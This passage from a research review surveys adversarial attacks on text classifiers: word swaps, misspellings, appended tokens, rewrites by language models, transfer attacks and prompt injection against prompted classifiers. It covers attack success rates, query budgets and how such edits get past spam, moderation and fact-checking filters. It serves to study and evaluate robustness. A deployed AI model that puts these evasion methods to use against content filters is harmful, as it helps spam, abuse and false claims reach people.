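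Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler's success rate depended heavily on which text the sentence check used for comparison. The version of TextFooler they used compared each altered text with the text from the previous step, so it could drift away from the original in small steps. Comparing it with the original instead, at the same minimum similarity, cut the success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Raising the minimum word similarity to 0.8 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.9 lowered the rates further, to 7.5% and 11.1%.

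These low rates are not a reliable estimate of the share of texts that have a valid adversarial example, because strict limits reject some good swaps and let some bad ones through. Hauser and colleagues point out that their workers accepted some swaps well below the limits that Morris and colleagues chose. Chiang and Lee found that the stricter TextFooler often just changes a word's ending, as in "turmoil in world oil marketed". The true share could be below 5% or above 15%, but the results show that 85% or 90% should not be taken at face value.

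Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) similarly estimate, in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, that up to 70% of adversarial examples lose their meaning. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a test collection of curated attacks, reports that its filters removed more than 85% of the examples from most attack methods and left success rates below 11%. But the filters dropped around 60% to 80% of the examples because they didn't work well against other models, so most of the removals aren't evidence of lost meaning.

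Better candidate words may raise the share of valid examples again. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) used a large language model to propose the replacements, and both human readers and GPT-4 rated the results well above those of older attacks. In the essay *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, Dyrmishi notes that the 378-person survey predates the recent surge in language models that write fluent, convincing text.

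### Why the studies disagree

Readers gave the original label to 85.9% of TextFooler's altered texts, but Hauser and colleagues estimate that only about 4% of its attacks are valid. Both findings can be true because a text can keep its label even if its meaning has changed or readers can tell it was altered.

In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (*Computational Linguistics*, 2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras studied only whether readers notice that a text has been altered. They report 3,715 ratings of film-review sentences, on a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote it without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Unaltered sentences averaged 2.05 and altered ones 2.42, so readers on average leaned towards a human author for both.

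The genetic attack has been through more of these tests than most, which makes it possible to compare the questions without changing the attack.

| Question | Study | Genetic attack | Unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sentiment does the text have? | Alzantot and colleagues | 92.3% original label | not reported |
| Which sentiment does the text have? | Dyrmishi and colleagues | 84.2% original label | 88.8% |
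| How similar are the two texts? (1 = very similar, 4 = very different) | Alzantot and colleagues | 2.23 | – |
| Do the changes preserve the meaning? (1 = no, 5 = yes) | Morris and colleagues | 2.70 | – |
| Does the text preserve the meaning? (1 = no, 4 = yes) | Dyrmishi and colleagues | 2.67 | – |
| Did a computer alter the text? | Dyrmishi and colleagues | 46.5% yes | 21.4% |
| How sure are you that a computer altered it? (1 = human, 5 = computer) | Tonni and colleagues | 2.23 | 2.05 |

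The label is the easiest part of a text's meaning to preserve. A review usually gives several signs of its writer's opinion, and a news story about a poisoned presidential candidate remains world news even if the altered version says a scientist analysed his lineage. When Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o judge altered AG News texts, it assigned the original topic to 87.4% of LBA's texts but rated only 15.5% of them as fully understandable.

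The wording of a question about meaning affects the answers. Morris and colleagues argue that readers will call two texts "similar" if they differ by only a few words, even when those words change what the text says. Similarly, Hauser and colleagues argue that readers may not bother to look for the differences in long documents. They showed readers only a short passage with the changed word highlighted, which made every fault easy to see. This is a good way to judge a word substitution, but it doesn't reflect how people read reviews.

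Suspicion is a separate measure because the reader sees only one text. A fluent sentence does not look suspicious, even if its meaning has been reversed. Among the nine attacks in the large survey, for example, BAE tied for last at keeping the label, but only the genetic attack aroused less suspicion.

The two studies of suspicion also disagree on how much more often readers suspect altered texts than unaltered ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues found a gap of 39 percentage points. If ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion in Tonni and colleagues' data, readers suspected 27% of altered sentences and 17% of unaltered ones. If every rating above 1 counts, the figures are 71% and 61%. Tonni and colleagues note that the 71% is closer to the 60.3% in the earlier survey, but the gap is only ten points with either cut-off. Readers found the task hard, and all three raters agreed on only 43 of 315 sentences.

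An attack success should be thrown out only if the altered text no longer fits its original label. If a review is clumsy but still plainly hostile, a classifier that calls it positive has made a mistake. The 96% to 99% from Hauser and colleagues is therefore not the share of successes to throw out. The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues suggests a much smaller share, roughly a quarter to a half for sentiment attacks overall, with large differences between attacks.

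### Random versions need the same filter

Invalid swaps can distort the comparison with random noise because an attack tends to select them. An accurate classifier will change its answer when the meaning changes, so a search for changed answers favours words that change the meaning. Random draws from the same lists also include invalid swaps, but they don't favour the ones that reverse the sentiment.

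Having people check whether the attack's successes keep the correct label, but not checking the random results, makes the comparison unfair. As an invented example, suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of texts, and readers find that 30% of those successes keep the correct label. The attack's success rate falls to 24%. Suppose also that 60 of 100 random versions keep the label, and that the classifier changes its answer on two of those 60 and ten of the other 40. The random changes then have a success rate of 12% if unchecked and 2% if checked the same way, so comparing 24% with 12% understates the attack's advantage.

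| | Attack success | Random failures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80% | 12 of 100 = 12% | 6.7 |
| Filter on the attack only | 24% | 12 of 100 = 12% | 2 |
| Filter on both | 24% | 2 of 60 = 3.3% | 7.2 |

Filtering only the attack makes the gap between it and random noise look far too small. Filtering both makes the absolute rates much lower but leaves the ratio about the same as at the start, though with other numbers it could rise or fall. The denominator for random noise must also exclude the versions that lost their label, since they gave the classifier no chance to be wrong about the original label. The attack's denominator stays the same because it counts original texts.

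The 24% may still be too low. An attack stops at its first success, so if that success is invalid, the text may have a valid adversarial example that the attack never reached. It is better to apply the filter during the search, as Morris and colleagues did, and to draw the random versions under the same rules.

Unfiltered random tests can also overstate a classifier's robustness. If a random swap turns "good" into "bad" and the classifier still answers "positive", the test counts that as correct. A classifier that ignored most words would score very well on such a test.

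None of the random controls in the earlier sections included human labels for the randomly altered texts. Mozes and colleagues' random synonyms probably needed them most. Yang and colleagues' random versions could change far more words than their attack did, so the correct label had more chances to change. That makes BERT's high robust fraction hard to interpret, since some answers counted as correct may have been wrong for the new text.

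### When a clumsy text is good enough

An attacker's text doesn't have to satisfy a panel of readers. According to Tonni and colleagues, Chen and colleagues argued in 2022 that adversarial texts needn't go unnoticed, and gave the example of someone trying to get an insult past a content filter. The insult has to reach its target and still be offensive, but it doesn't have to sound natural. Morris and colleagues mention illegal copies of documents, whose readers know the file has been altered and don't mind as long as they can follow it.

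How far this reply holds depends on who reads the text after the classifier:

- **Nobody reads it.** If a company only counts positive and negative reviews, even an ungrammatical text can shift the total. Neither grammar nor suspicion limits the attacker here.
- **A willing or targeted reader sees it.** Abuse, spam between people who know the code, and banned advertisements must keep their message but can look odd. Turning "I hate" into "I love" would get past the filter and defeat the purpose.
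- **The text has to persuade someone.** Phishing emails, fake news and fake reviews need to keep their message and look genuine, so the results on suspicion count against most of the older attacks.
- **A moderator checks it.** Odd wording may draw attention to the text, but only if the classifier's answer doesn't keep it out of the moderator's queue.

The reply doesn't justify counting a text as a successful attack if its correct label has changed. If an altered review now reads as positive, a classifier that labels it positive has made no mistake, and someone who wanted that label could simply have written a positive review.

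## Are classifiers built on large language models less vulnerable?

Most of the attack results so far come from LSTMs, convolutional networks and classifiers about the size of BERT. A company can turn a much larger language model into a classifier in two ways.

A company can fine-tune a large language model with a classification head. Developers replace the model's last layer, which normally predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), with one that scores each label, then train the model on labelled texts. BERT classifiers have the same design on a smaller scale. Alternatively, the company can prompt the model without changing it. Each request contains an instruction, such as "Decide whether this review is positive or negative", followed by the text, and the model writes out the label. Prompting needs no labelled examples, but the model receives the instruction and the text together,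 so an attacker can hide instructions in the text (prompt injection).

Classifiers built on large language models could be "less vulnerable" in three senses. There is good evidence that they get more ordinary texts right, mixed evidence that accidental changes affect them less, and weak evidence that an attacker's search for adversarial examples fails more often.

### Accuracy on ordinary texts

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*, fine-tuned Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. On IMDB reviews and spam emails, every model classified more than 85% of the texts correctly, and larger models generally did better.

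Prompted models have improved too. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, found that the older Llama-2-13B recognised 98% of spam text messages but only 16% of hateful tweets and 2% of false political statements. Llama-3-70B recognised 89% of the tweets and 69% of the statements, and GPT-4o recognised 93% and 87%. But every text in these tests was spam, hateful, toxic or false, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

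An early test of ChatGPT has a similar weakness. Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*, report 89.4% accuracy in classifying Amazon reviews as positive, negative or neutral. Since 89.9% of the reviews were positive, a program that always answered "positive" would have done slightly better. They also ran the same test in June and December 2023, and the December version was worse at recognising neutral reviews. A prompted classifier's accuracy can therefore change when the provider updates the model, even if the classifier's owner changes nothing.

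### Tolerance of noise

Ouyang and colleagues also changed one word in each text and measured ChatGPT's accuracy again.

| Change | Amazon reviews | Film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 81% |
| Typing error | 76% | 61% |
| Letters replaced with look-alike symbols | 65% | 74% |
| Word replaced with one that sounds the same | 84% | 74% |
| Synonym | 58% | 39% |

The paper concludes that the system is robust against all four changes, with some weakness to synonyms. That is generous, given that one typing error lowered accuracy by 13 points on reviews that average 50 words. The paper also lists 1,101 sentences, but the sentence results seem to come from a sample of only 31. All the figures in that column are possible with 31 sentences, while accuracies of 61.29% and 38.71% are impossible with 1,101.

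The synonyms came from the PWWS method, which picks words for their effect on a classifier, so the greater damage they did may reflect the choice of words as well as the type of change. Some of the damage may also have come from randomness in ChatGPT, which could answer the same request differently even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The paper doesn't report how often the label changed without an edit.

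Newer models did far better in tests by Sultana and colleagues, which included an older method, PromptAttack, as a baseline. PromptAttack has a language model add typos and stray characters, swap synonyms or paraphrase the text, without working out why the classifier chose its label. Its edits fooled GPT-4o on about two of 660 texts and Llama-3-70B on about one of 650.

This is good evidence that these models tolerate noise in blatantly harmful text, such as severely toxic comments, but the samples included no other kind. Unguided changes are unlikely to change the label when a classifier starts out very confident. The result doesn't show how often noise would change a sentiment or topic label, or whether it would cause these models to flag harmless messages. Strange spelling may make a message look more like spam, as it did in Hummel and colleagues' test.

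### Adding ten tokens to the end

Howe and colleagues tested resistance to search-based attacks by letting an attacker add tokens after the text but not change the text itself. This avoids most of the problems with altered meanings, since a negative film review that ends in a string like "fruit Service requires" is still negative. They also checked a sample by hand to confirm that the labels still applied.

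They used three attacks:

- **RandomToken** adds ten tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. If the label doesn't change, it draws ten new ones, up to 1,280 times.
- **GCG**, short for "greedy coordinate gradient", also adds ten tokens but needs white-box access. In each round, it uses gradients to shortlist 256 replacements for each position, tests 128 single-token changes and keeps the best one. It ran for ten rounds on IMDB and Spam.
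- **BEAST** builds an ending of 25 tokens step by step, keeping seven candidate endings as it goes.

On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, larger models were not consistently harder to attack, and GCG succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million.

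Adam Gleave, a co-author of the paper, said in a talk that the attack's success rate on Spam fell from around 90% to 10% across the full range of model sizes. Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, calls this "really quite inefficient" because the largest model is about 1,000 times the size of the smallest. The odds of success fell by a factor of 81, from 9:1 to 1:9. A 1,000-fold increase in size is about ten doublings, so if the decline were even, each doubling would divide the odds by about 1.55. At that rate, doubling the size of a model that the attack fools half the time would reduce the success rate only to about 39%.

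In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier account of the project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) repeated the fine-tuning with different random starting points and with versions of each model saved near the end of its original training. These variations sometimes affected robustness more than a tenfold difference in model size. The researchers suggest that training can arrive at many solutions that work equally well on ordinary texts, only some of which withstand attacks.

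A larger model may also just take longer to break. With more rounds, GCG's success rate approached 100%. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship with the formula

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a × log₁₀(κ) + b,

where ρ is the success rate, κ is the computation spent on the attack, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. The odds of success then grow in proportion to κ^a. Suppose an attack starts with a 10% success rate against two models, and a is 1 for the smaller model and 0.5 for the larger one. (These values are invented.) With 100 times as much computation, the success rate rises to 92% against the smaller model and 53% against the larger one.

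GCG usually gained less from extra computation against larger models, but this was not always true of other attacks. On Spam, BEAST gained more against larger models than against smaller ones, in both the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. The benefit of size also depends on whether an attacker's effort is measured in computation or in attempts. Each attempt on a larger model takes more computation, but an outsider who can send only a limited number of queries cares about the number of attempts. Attacks needed more rounds to reach the same success rate against larger Pythia models, but a similar number against Qwen2.5 models of different sizes.

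None of these models had been trained to resist attacks, and the results apply only to attacks that add tokens. Howe and colleagues mention a 2024 paper by Yang and others that tested word substitutions and also found that larger models were not consistently more robust. However, some of the altered texts in that paper no longer had a clear label.

### Random endings and repeated tries

Comparing RandomToken with GCG on IMDB and Spam comes close to the fair test of random and chosen changes described earlier. Both attacks add ten tokens and test about 1,280 endings, since GCG tests 128 in each of ten rounds. The main difference is that GCG uses the model's gradients and builds on its best result so far.

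Howe and colleagues call RandomToken a significantly weaker attack. Gleave calls it "really stupid" but says it works surprisingly well against some models. The paper graphs the attack's success rates without printing the numbers, so they can't be compared exactly with those for older classifiers. Increasing model size was about as unreliable a defense against random tokens as it was against GCG.

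RandomToken gets up to 1,280 tries at each text, so a high success rate wouldn't mean that a classifier handles noise badly. RandomToken is better understood as an attack that needs only hard-label access.

### When a language model writes the attack

Sultana and colleagues gave the attacker much more freedom. Their attack, Dynamic Deceptor, rewrites the whole text and needs only hard-label access to the classifier:

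1. A language model explains why the classifier probably chose its label.
2. A second prompt turns that explanation into instructions for rewriting the text.
3. The model follows the instructions and submits the new version to the classifier.
4. A similarity check scores the new version against the original from 1 to 10, and a low score counts as a failure.

If the attempt fails, the result goes back into the instructions, for up to eight rounds. With GPT-4o, this cost an average of seven cents per text. The table compares this method's success rates with those of PromptAttack's unguided edits. In each case, the same model served as both attacker and classifier.

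| Texts | GPT-4o, unguided | GPT-4o, Dynamic Deceptor | Llama-3-70B, unguided | Llama-3-70B, Dynamic Deceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 1.0% | 51.5% | 0% | 63.5% |
| Other spam | 0% | 47.4% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 0% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 0% | 75.0% | 0% | 86.0% |
| False political statements | 1.1% | 65.5% | 0% | 100% |

The highest rates are the least convincing because some of the rewrites changed the meaning of the text. One tweet gave a woman a score out of ten and used an insulting word for her. The attacking model, instructed to remove the offensive language, called her "this person" instead. A classifier that no longer labels the tweet offensive may well be right. In another example, a false statement that a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee became the different claim that he had supported it.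 Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that many rewritten texts were less aggressive than the originals. They used language models to check similarity and report no ratings by human readers.

The spam results are more credible because a rewritten advertisement can still serve its purpose. In one example, a message urging people to call a freephone number became a polite notice about a billing change, with the same number to call. Yet a sentence encoder of the kind many older attacks use gave this pair a similarity of only 0.29, and gave 0.82 to two sentences describing a project as a complete success and a complete failure. But even the spam rates are probably too high, since the rewriting often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. An attacker would have to put the real details back, which might make the message recognisable as spam again.

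Dynamic Deceptor could change far more than PromptAttack did, including the details that made a message spam, so the gap between about 50% and 1% doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The results do show that a prompted model's tolerance of typos and synonyms does little to predict how it will handle text rewritten by a determined attacker.

Rewritten texts also fooled classifiers that weren't used in the search. Of the spam text messages that had fooled GPT-4o, 86% also fooled a separate, publicly available classifier, and for the other spam the figure was 99%. That classifier already missed about 10% of unaltered spam. Getting past a second classifier also doesn't confirm that an attack is valid, because both classifiers would also let through a text that is no longer spam.

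Prompt injection, another baseline in the study, succeeded on 38% to 100% of texts against Llama-3-70B, depending on the dataset, but on no more than 6% against GPT-4o. Sultana and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's training, which taught it to prioritize the developer's instructions over text from users. Such training can evidently block one type of attack without blocking others.

GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B both date from 2024, so these percentages are not estimates for current models. Attacks also succeeded in the more recent 2026 tests of Jev described earlier.

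### Arabic

Nearly all the results so far are for English, and other languages allow different changes. Arabic writers, for example, usually leave out the marks for short vowels, and some letters differ only by a dot. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) tested five fine-tuned BERT-type models on classifying the sentiment of Arabic tweets. These models provide little evidence about the largest language models, but they show how much results can vary between models of similar design. The table gives accuracy before and after each change.

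| Model | Before | Vowel marks added | Similar letters | Dialect spellings | Word swaps | Conjunctions replaced | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 0% | 91% | 81% | 36% | 14% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 86% | 97% | 60% | 97.5% | 14% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 17% | 64% | 70.7% | 73.5% | 22% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45% | 48% | 65% | 47.8% | 83% | 28% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 73% | 80% | 50% | 55% | 11% |

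Accuracy on ordinary tweets was a poor predictor of accuracy on altered ones. AraBERT scored seven points higher than mBERT, a multilingual model, on ordinary tweets, but 43 points lower when the tweets contained vowel marks. The classifiers could not learn to handle these marks during fine-tuning because the training tweets had none. MARBERT withstood most changes to letters, perhaps because its original training data included many tweets in dialect and mixed scripts. But its accuracy fell by 39 points when words were swapped, compared with 13 points for AraBERT.

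Some of these accuracies are too low to result from noise. AraBERT's 0% is far below what guessing would give, which suggests that the changes were selected to fool it or that the altered tweets mostly had the same label. The paper describes the letter changes both as ignoring which characters matter and as tailored to each model, so it is unclear how they were chosen.

The paraphrase results are also open to doubt, because many of the paraphrases may have reversed the sentiment. A summarising model wrote a single set for all five classifiers, and their accuracy fell to between 11% and 28%. Five different classifiers would be unlikely to get so many paraphrases wrong if the meaning had been kept. Alajmi and colleagues checked similarity only with automatic scores and did not ask Arabic readers to label the new texts.

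## What can an attacker of a deployed classifier see and do?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided what the attacker could see. Some deployed classifiers return confidence scores, while others show the writer of a text nothing. To judge how exposed a classifier is, its owner needs to know who would gain from a wrong label, whether those people write the text, what they see afterwards, how often they can try, and whether anyone checks the label.

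The table gives plausible answers for four common uses, though any particular company's set-up may differ.

| | Internal news router | Brand-sentiment dashboard | Review filter | Moderation queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains from a wrong label? | Hardly anyone, except perhaps a publicist | A rival, or an agency paid by results | Sellers of fake reviews | People posting abuse or spam |
| Who writes the text? | Staff and news agencies | Anyone who posts in public | The attacker | The attacker |
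| What does the attacker see? | Usually nothing | Outsiders see nothing, but an agency may see scores | Whether the review appears | Whether the comment appears |
| How many attempts? | Few | Many, without feedback | A few per account | Many, until a ban |
| Who checks the answer? | Editors notice misplaced stories | Nobody reads most posts | Staff, after complaints | Moderators see only what the classifier flags |

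The news router faces the least risk from attackers. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that attackers are less likely to target an internal model that customers never use. Most of the router's mistakes will come from unusual wording and new subjects.

The dashboard is easy to manipulate, but adversarial examples are a poor way to do it. A rival who wants it to show more anger can post angry messages, which the classifier will label correctly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) treats an easier attack like this as a sign that a focus on adversarial examples may miss what matters for a system's security. An agency that wanted to hide complaints would need the classifier to mislabel them, but the agency can't edit what customers write.

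The review filter and the moderation queue are much more exposed. In both, the attacker writes the whole text, needs the classifier to mislabel it, and finds out whether it did, which amounts to hard-label access.

Any of the four may be more exposed than it looks if the company buys its classifier from a cloud provider. An attacker who guesses the provider can open an account there and test texts privately, possibly with access to scores, before posting anything. The company's own records would contain only the text that was finally posted.

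### How much access companies give

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported a system that gave outsiders both the model and the ability to submit inputs, as white-box attacks require. Another 34.6% had systems that met the conditions for black-box attacks.

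They also asked how many queries an outsider could submit.

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Eight of the eleven black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared with these answers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that few companies allow. They conclude that research often overestimates what attackers can do. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries would still be within the limits of the 24.1% of systems that allow more or set no limit, and reducing it to 100 queries would add only another 4.8% of systems. For many systems, then, whether outsiders can submit queries at all matters more than how many they can submit.

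The survey covered every use of AI, not just text, and its respondents were mostly in Europe and North America. It had no question about whether systems reveal confidence scores or only labels, because trial participants found such questions too specific. Grosse and colleagues also warn that respondents could report only the channels they knew about, so the real exposure may be higher. For example, the owner of a brand dashboard might well answer that outsiders can't query it, even though anyone who posts about the brand supplies it with input.

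### Fifty queries and no scores

The hard-label attacks that Guo and colleagues compared in 2026 all begin by replacing randomly chosen words with random synonyms, one at a time, until the classifier gives a wrong answer. They then restore as many of the original words as they can while keeping the wrong label, and use the remaining queries to improve the text.

Guo and colleagues' own attack, LBA, makes these improvements by proposing random synonyms for the words that have already changed. Before querying the classifier, it estimates how close each new version is to the original, how fluent it is, and how often changes at that position have flipped the label. It submits mainly the versions with favorable estimates.

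The table shows results against BERT with the smallest budget for each dataset. TextFooler had the same budget and could also read the scores.

| Dataset | Queries per text | Success with labels only | Words changed by LBA | Success of TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 16.1% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 32.2% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 40.3% |

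TextFooler did worse despite using more of the classifier's output because it uses many of its queries to rank words and rejects versions that differ too much from the original. The label-only attacks accept any version that flips the label, then make it more similar to the original. When TextFooler was allowed three times as many queries on MR, its success rate rose to 73.2%.

All the label-only attacks had the same success rate because they shared the same starting procedure, which keeps adding random synonym swaps to a text and stops at the first wrong answer. The rates therefore measure how often random swaps succeed when used this way. A classifier that passes a test with one random version of each text may still fail almost every time against this procedure.

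Longer texts are more likely to keep their correct label after an attack alters them. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label the texts that LBA had altered to fool BERT. It gave the original label to 94.7% of the Yelp reviews, compared with 98.4% of unaltered ones. On the shorter MR texts, the figure fell from 91.5% before the changes to 66.2% after them. LBA's 97.1% success rate on Yelp is therefore mostly genuine, but its 90.7% rate on MR is much too high.

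Guo and colleagues say they also attacked GPT-4o, although the model name in their settings is that of a smaller "mini" version. The label-only attacks succeeded on 71.7% of MR texts with 50 queries and on 50.7% of Yelp reviews with 200. LBA had to change 20% of the words in the MR texts and 22% in the Yelp reviews, far more than against BERT. Nobody checked whether these particular texts kept their meaning.

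Fifty queries are cheap on a service that charges a fraction of a cent for each. On a review site, an attacker would have to post about fifty versions of the same review, which is harder to hide.

### Commercial services in 2018

TextBugger is an attack that misspells or replaces the words that most affect a classifier's output. Li and colleagues tested it on nine online sentiment services and on fastText, a downloadable model from Facebook. The attack used the models' confidence scores but no information about how the models worked.

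| Service or model | Accuracy on IMDB before | Success on IMDB | Words changed on IMDB | Success on MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 86.9% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 98.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 100% | 5.7% | 96.8% |
| Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 100% | 1.2% | 95.7% |
| fastText | 86.7% | 85.4% | 5.0% | 65.5% |
| ParallelDots | 63.5% | 92.0% | 2.2% | 91.7% |
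| TheySay | 86.0% | 94.3% | 4.1% | 90.2% |
| Aylien | 70.0% | 90.0% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| TextProcessing | 81.7% | 97.2% | 8.9% | 87.0% |
| Mashape | 88.0% | 65.7% | 6.1% | 94.8% |

Amazon's service misclassified reviews of average length after changes to two or three words. It labelled one review negative with 100% confidence, then positive with 89% confidence after three misspellings, including a space inside "weak". The attack took less than five seconds per review on Amazon's service and about 134 seconds on TheySay's.

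TextBugger also changed the output of services that detect toxic comments. Google's Perspective API classified 98.7% of unaltered comments correctly, and the attack succeeded on 60.1%.

Few of these successful attacks work by obscuring the text's meaning, since most readers can still recognise a misspelled "terrible". Li and colleagues had 297 crowd workers label 500 altered and 500 unaltered texts, and the workers correctly labelled 94.9% of the altered texts and 95.5% of the unaltered ones.

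However, the percentages are from 2018. Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies, which replied that they would fix them in the next version. Later studies give some idea of how newer products behave, but they used different methods on different systems. They include Guo and colleagues' test of GPT-4o and the 2026 tests of Jev, which also changed its decisions under attack. None of these results shows how often TextBugger would succeed on Google's or Amazon's current service.

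### Practising on a substitute

An attacker who can't query the target can train or download a substitute model for the same task and attack that instead, with white-box access and no query limit. The attacker then submits the finished text to the real target, often only once, hoping that the attack transfers, meaning that both models make the same mistake.

Li and colleagues built adversarial reviews against their own three classifiers and sent them to five of the services and models above. The new targets misclassified between 14.5% and 39.5% of the reviews. The highest rate was for Azure on MR, where a direct attack had succeeded on 96.8%. For toxic comments, transfer rates ranged from 23.1% to 54.3%.

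Even these rates may be too high. Amazon's service mislabelled 24.7% of unaltered IMDB reviews, and the transfer rate for IMDB reviews on that service was between 19.0% and 25.1%. Li and colleagues don't mention leaving out reviews that a service already got wrong. If they counted those reviews, some of the apparent transfer is ordinary error.

Attacks built on small models can transfer poorly to large ones. GPT-4o correctly classified 94.7% of LBA's altered Yelp reviews, so at most about 5% of the texts that fooled BERT also fooled GPT-4o. But complete rewrites may transfer better than word swaps. In the spam tests described earlier, most messages rewritten to fool GPT-4o also got past a separate spam classifier.

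A low transfer rate can still be enough for an attacker with many texts to place. If one fake review in five gets through and the outcomes are independent, an attacker who submits ten different reviews has an 89% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who needs one particular message to pass is much less likely to succeed.

Raff and colleagues describe a case involving a deployed spam filter from the company Proofpoint. The filter added metadata to the emails it processed. A third party used this metadata to build a copy of the model, found ways past the copy, and then used them on the deployed filter. The case shows how a system can leak information even when its owner never meant to offer a query service. But the people who found the weakness reported it to the company, and Raff and colleagues don't count it as a confirmed criminal attack. Other parts of Proofpoint's detection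 system also remained in place.

### Automated rewriting against whole systems

A deployed classifier is often one part of a longer process. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, attacked four fact-checking systems that search for evidence about a political claim and then judge it true or false. One language model rewrote each claim, and another revised the first model's instructions after every failure. The attacker could make ten attempts per claim and saw only the final true-or-false verdict.

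The table compares this method with rewriting under fixed instructions, and with TextBugger attacks that Bethany and colleagues prepared on a substitute model.

| System | TextBugger through a substitute | Rewriting, fixed instructions | Rewriting, revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ICL | 2.8% | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Verifact | 1.9% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ClaimBuster (older) | 23.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

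Most of the success came from rewriting the claim and trying again, since revising the instructions added only two to ten points. A company therefore can't assume that an attacker is harmless because they get only ten attempts and see only yes-or-no answers.

The comparison with TextBugger is unfair because only the rewriting method could query the real target. Bethany and colleagues also limited TextBugger to ten queries on the substitute, although an attacker could query their own model without limit. The near-zero results are therefore weak evidence of how well a careful transfer attack would do.

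The 97.0% for ClaimBuster also counts answers of "not enough information" as mistakes. Some of the rewrites may not be valid, because successful ones often added words such as "might" and "reportedly" to direct claims, and a claim that something reportedly happened can be true when the plain claim is false. GPT-4o and two similarity measures checked the meaning, but no human readers judged the successful rewrites. These were also fact-checking systems, so an attacker can exploit their search for evidence, a step that sentiment and topic classifiers don't have.

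### What real attackers do

Laboratory attacks usually start with a text that the researchers chose and change it as little as possible. Gilmer and colleagues argue that few real attackers work under such rules. A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement, and can write an entirely new one if the first fails. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need changes that people can't detect and found no compelling example.

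A simple attack, called the "test set attack", is to submit ordinary texts without altering them and wait for the classifier to make a mistake. If a filter misses 2% of advertisements, someone who writes 100 different ones can expect two to get through. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary texts makes this attack easier, even if it stops attacks that swap in synonyms.

Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a defence against one set of changes can fail against random changes outside that set. They tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had withstood many attacks limited to small changes. When they drew a line across each image at a random angle, which left the digit readable, the classifier failed after a median of six tries.

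Ian Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors on the paper about how much ordinary test errors reveal. He argues that, for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. A review filter with a 2% error rate may be safer than one with a 1% error rate if anyone can trigger the second filter's mistakes by adding the same word.

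Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. They found no failures caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They then examined phishing web pages from a security company whose detector had been uncertain about some 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most of these samples were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found decades-old tricks.

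In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing, not on attack algorithms. An attack that uses few queries can therefore take a great deal of human work, and an attacker who pays for that work may prefer a faster method that uses more queries.

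Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's four-layer spam detector. The first layers are meant to stop attacks that depend on many attempts, and only a few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system's response combines several layers and is delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell which change affected the result. In the hard-label experiments above, by contrast, the attacker got an immediate answer from a single model.

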